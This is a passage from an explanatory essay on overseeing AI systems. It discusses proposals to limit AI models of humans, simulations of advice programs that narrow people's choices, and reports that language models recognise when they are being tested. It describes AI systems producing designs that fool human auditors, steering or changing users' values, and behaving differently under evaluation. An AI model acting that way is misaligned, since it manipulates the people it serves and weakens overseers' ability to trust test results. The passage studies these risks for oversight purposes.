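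To see how much this could matter, suppose 10% of the designs an AI might produce are good, and all of those look good to the engineers. If 5% of the bad designs also look good by chance, 69% of the designs that pass the audit are good. If the AI's knowledge of people raises that 5% to 50%, only 18% are. The engineers are just as careful in both cases, but in the second their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

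Kumar and Garrabrant admit that the problem doesn't disappear without human models. If engineers reject designs that look bad and keep adjusting the AI until one passes, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when someone revises the system, whereas an AI with a human model can take the engineers' approval into account in everything it produces.

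They also worry about programming errors. A system with an accurate model of people needs only a small change to start using that model to manipulate them. If a mistake made a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal, the result would probably be worse for a goal about human preferences than for one about abstract puzzles.

Usefulness is the most obvious difficulty, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. People want AI to do things they value, and those things are hard to specify without a model of what people value. A recommendation system without a model of its users could offer everyone the same list or show the newest posts first. The chronological feed on X does roughly this, and people used it less.

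A system may also come to model humans without anyone intending it. The task of designing a transport network contains information about where people want to go, and even a puzzle contains some about its author. Oversight can add more, because a system that learns from people's comments on its reasoning also learns about the commenters.

Some harm requires only a very crude model of people, or none at all. The simulated pricing programs kept prices high using only estimates of what each price would earn. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated people who received advice from simple learning programs. The programs were truthful and didn't force anyone to do anything, yet small random biases in their advice could grow and narrow people's choices. When the programs could also affect what people valued, they changed those values drastically,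 even with a tenth to a hundredth of the influence that other factors had. The paper suggests a fixed limit on such influence. Because the simulated people were very simplified, the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

The proposal therefore seems most practical for tasks whose results people can test independently. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need a model of what biologists find convincing, and experiments can test its predictions. A system that runs a feed or a shop would lose much of its purpose without human models.

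### General models that recognise tests

Independent tests matter because general-purpose language models can sometimes tell when they are in a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested. A simple pricing program, by contrast, responds to the prices and sales it observes, whether they come from a market or a simulation.

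Newer models also show signs of knowing when they are being evaluated. The testing organisation Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of them, according to OpenAI's system card of November 2026.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it, so good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

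The overseers need to predict how the model will behave after the test, but the model may be able to predict what they want to see during it. Measurements from real use can help, as they did on the video app, but overseers can't safely wait until then to discover the most serious failures.

### What each explanation implies for an overseer

If goal complexity causes the gap in prediction, overseers should prefer short, published objectives and be wary of fixing each new problem by adding another term. An engagement score with extra terms for sleep, civility and political balance might produce better results, but overseers would find it harder to predict what the system would do when those terms conflicted. But a shorter objective wouldn't protect users from a system that predicts them well. The adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' study had very simple goals and still learned to steer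 people.

If the social training explanation is right, overseers have reason to control the data a system learns from. They could restrict the personal records in that data, or stop the system from learning while it is in use. A recommendation system that had stopped learning couldn't have adjusted to people's reactions to the sleep reminders, but it would also have become outdated as users' interests changed. Overseers would also need experience of their own, which they could get by running regular experiments on the live system. These would probably be more useful than another copy of the code.

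If compute matters most, overseers need enough of it to run the system on many simulated users before releasing it, or they could limit how much the system can use. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but extra compute helps overseers only if the simulation includes the situation that causes trouble. A company could have simulated a million users of its video app and still missed the effect of the sleep reminders if none of the simulated users were interested in celebrities.
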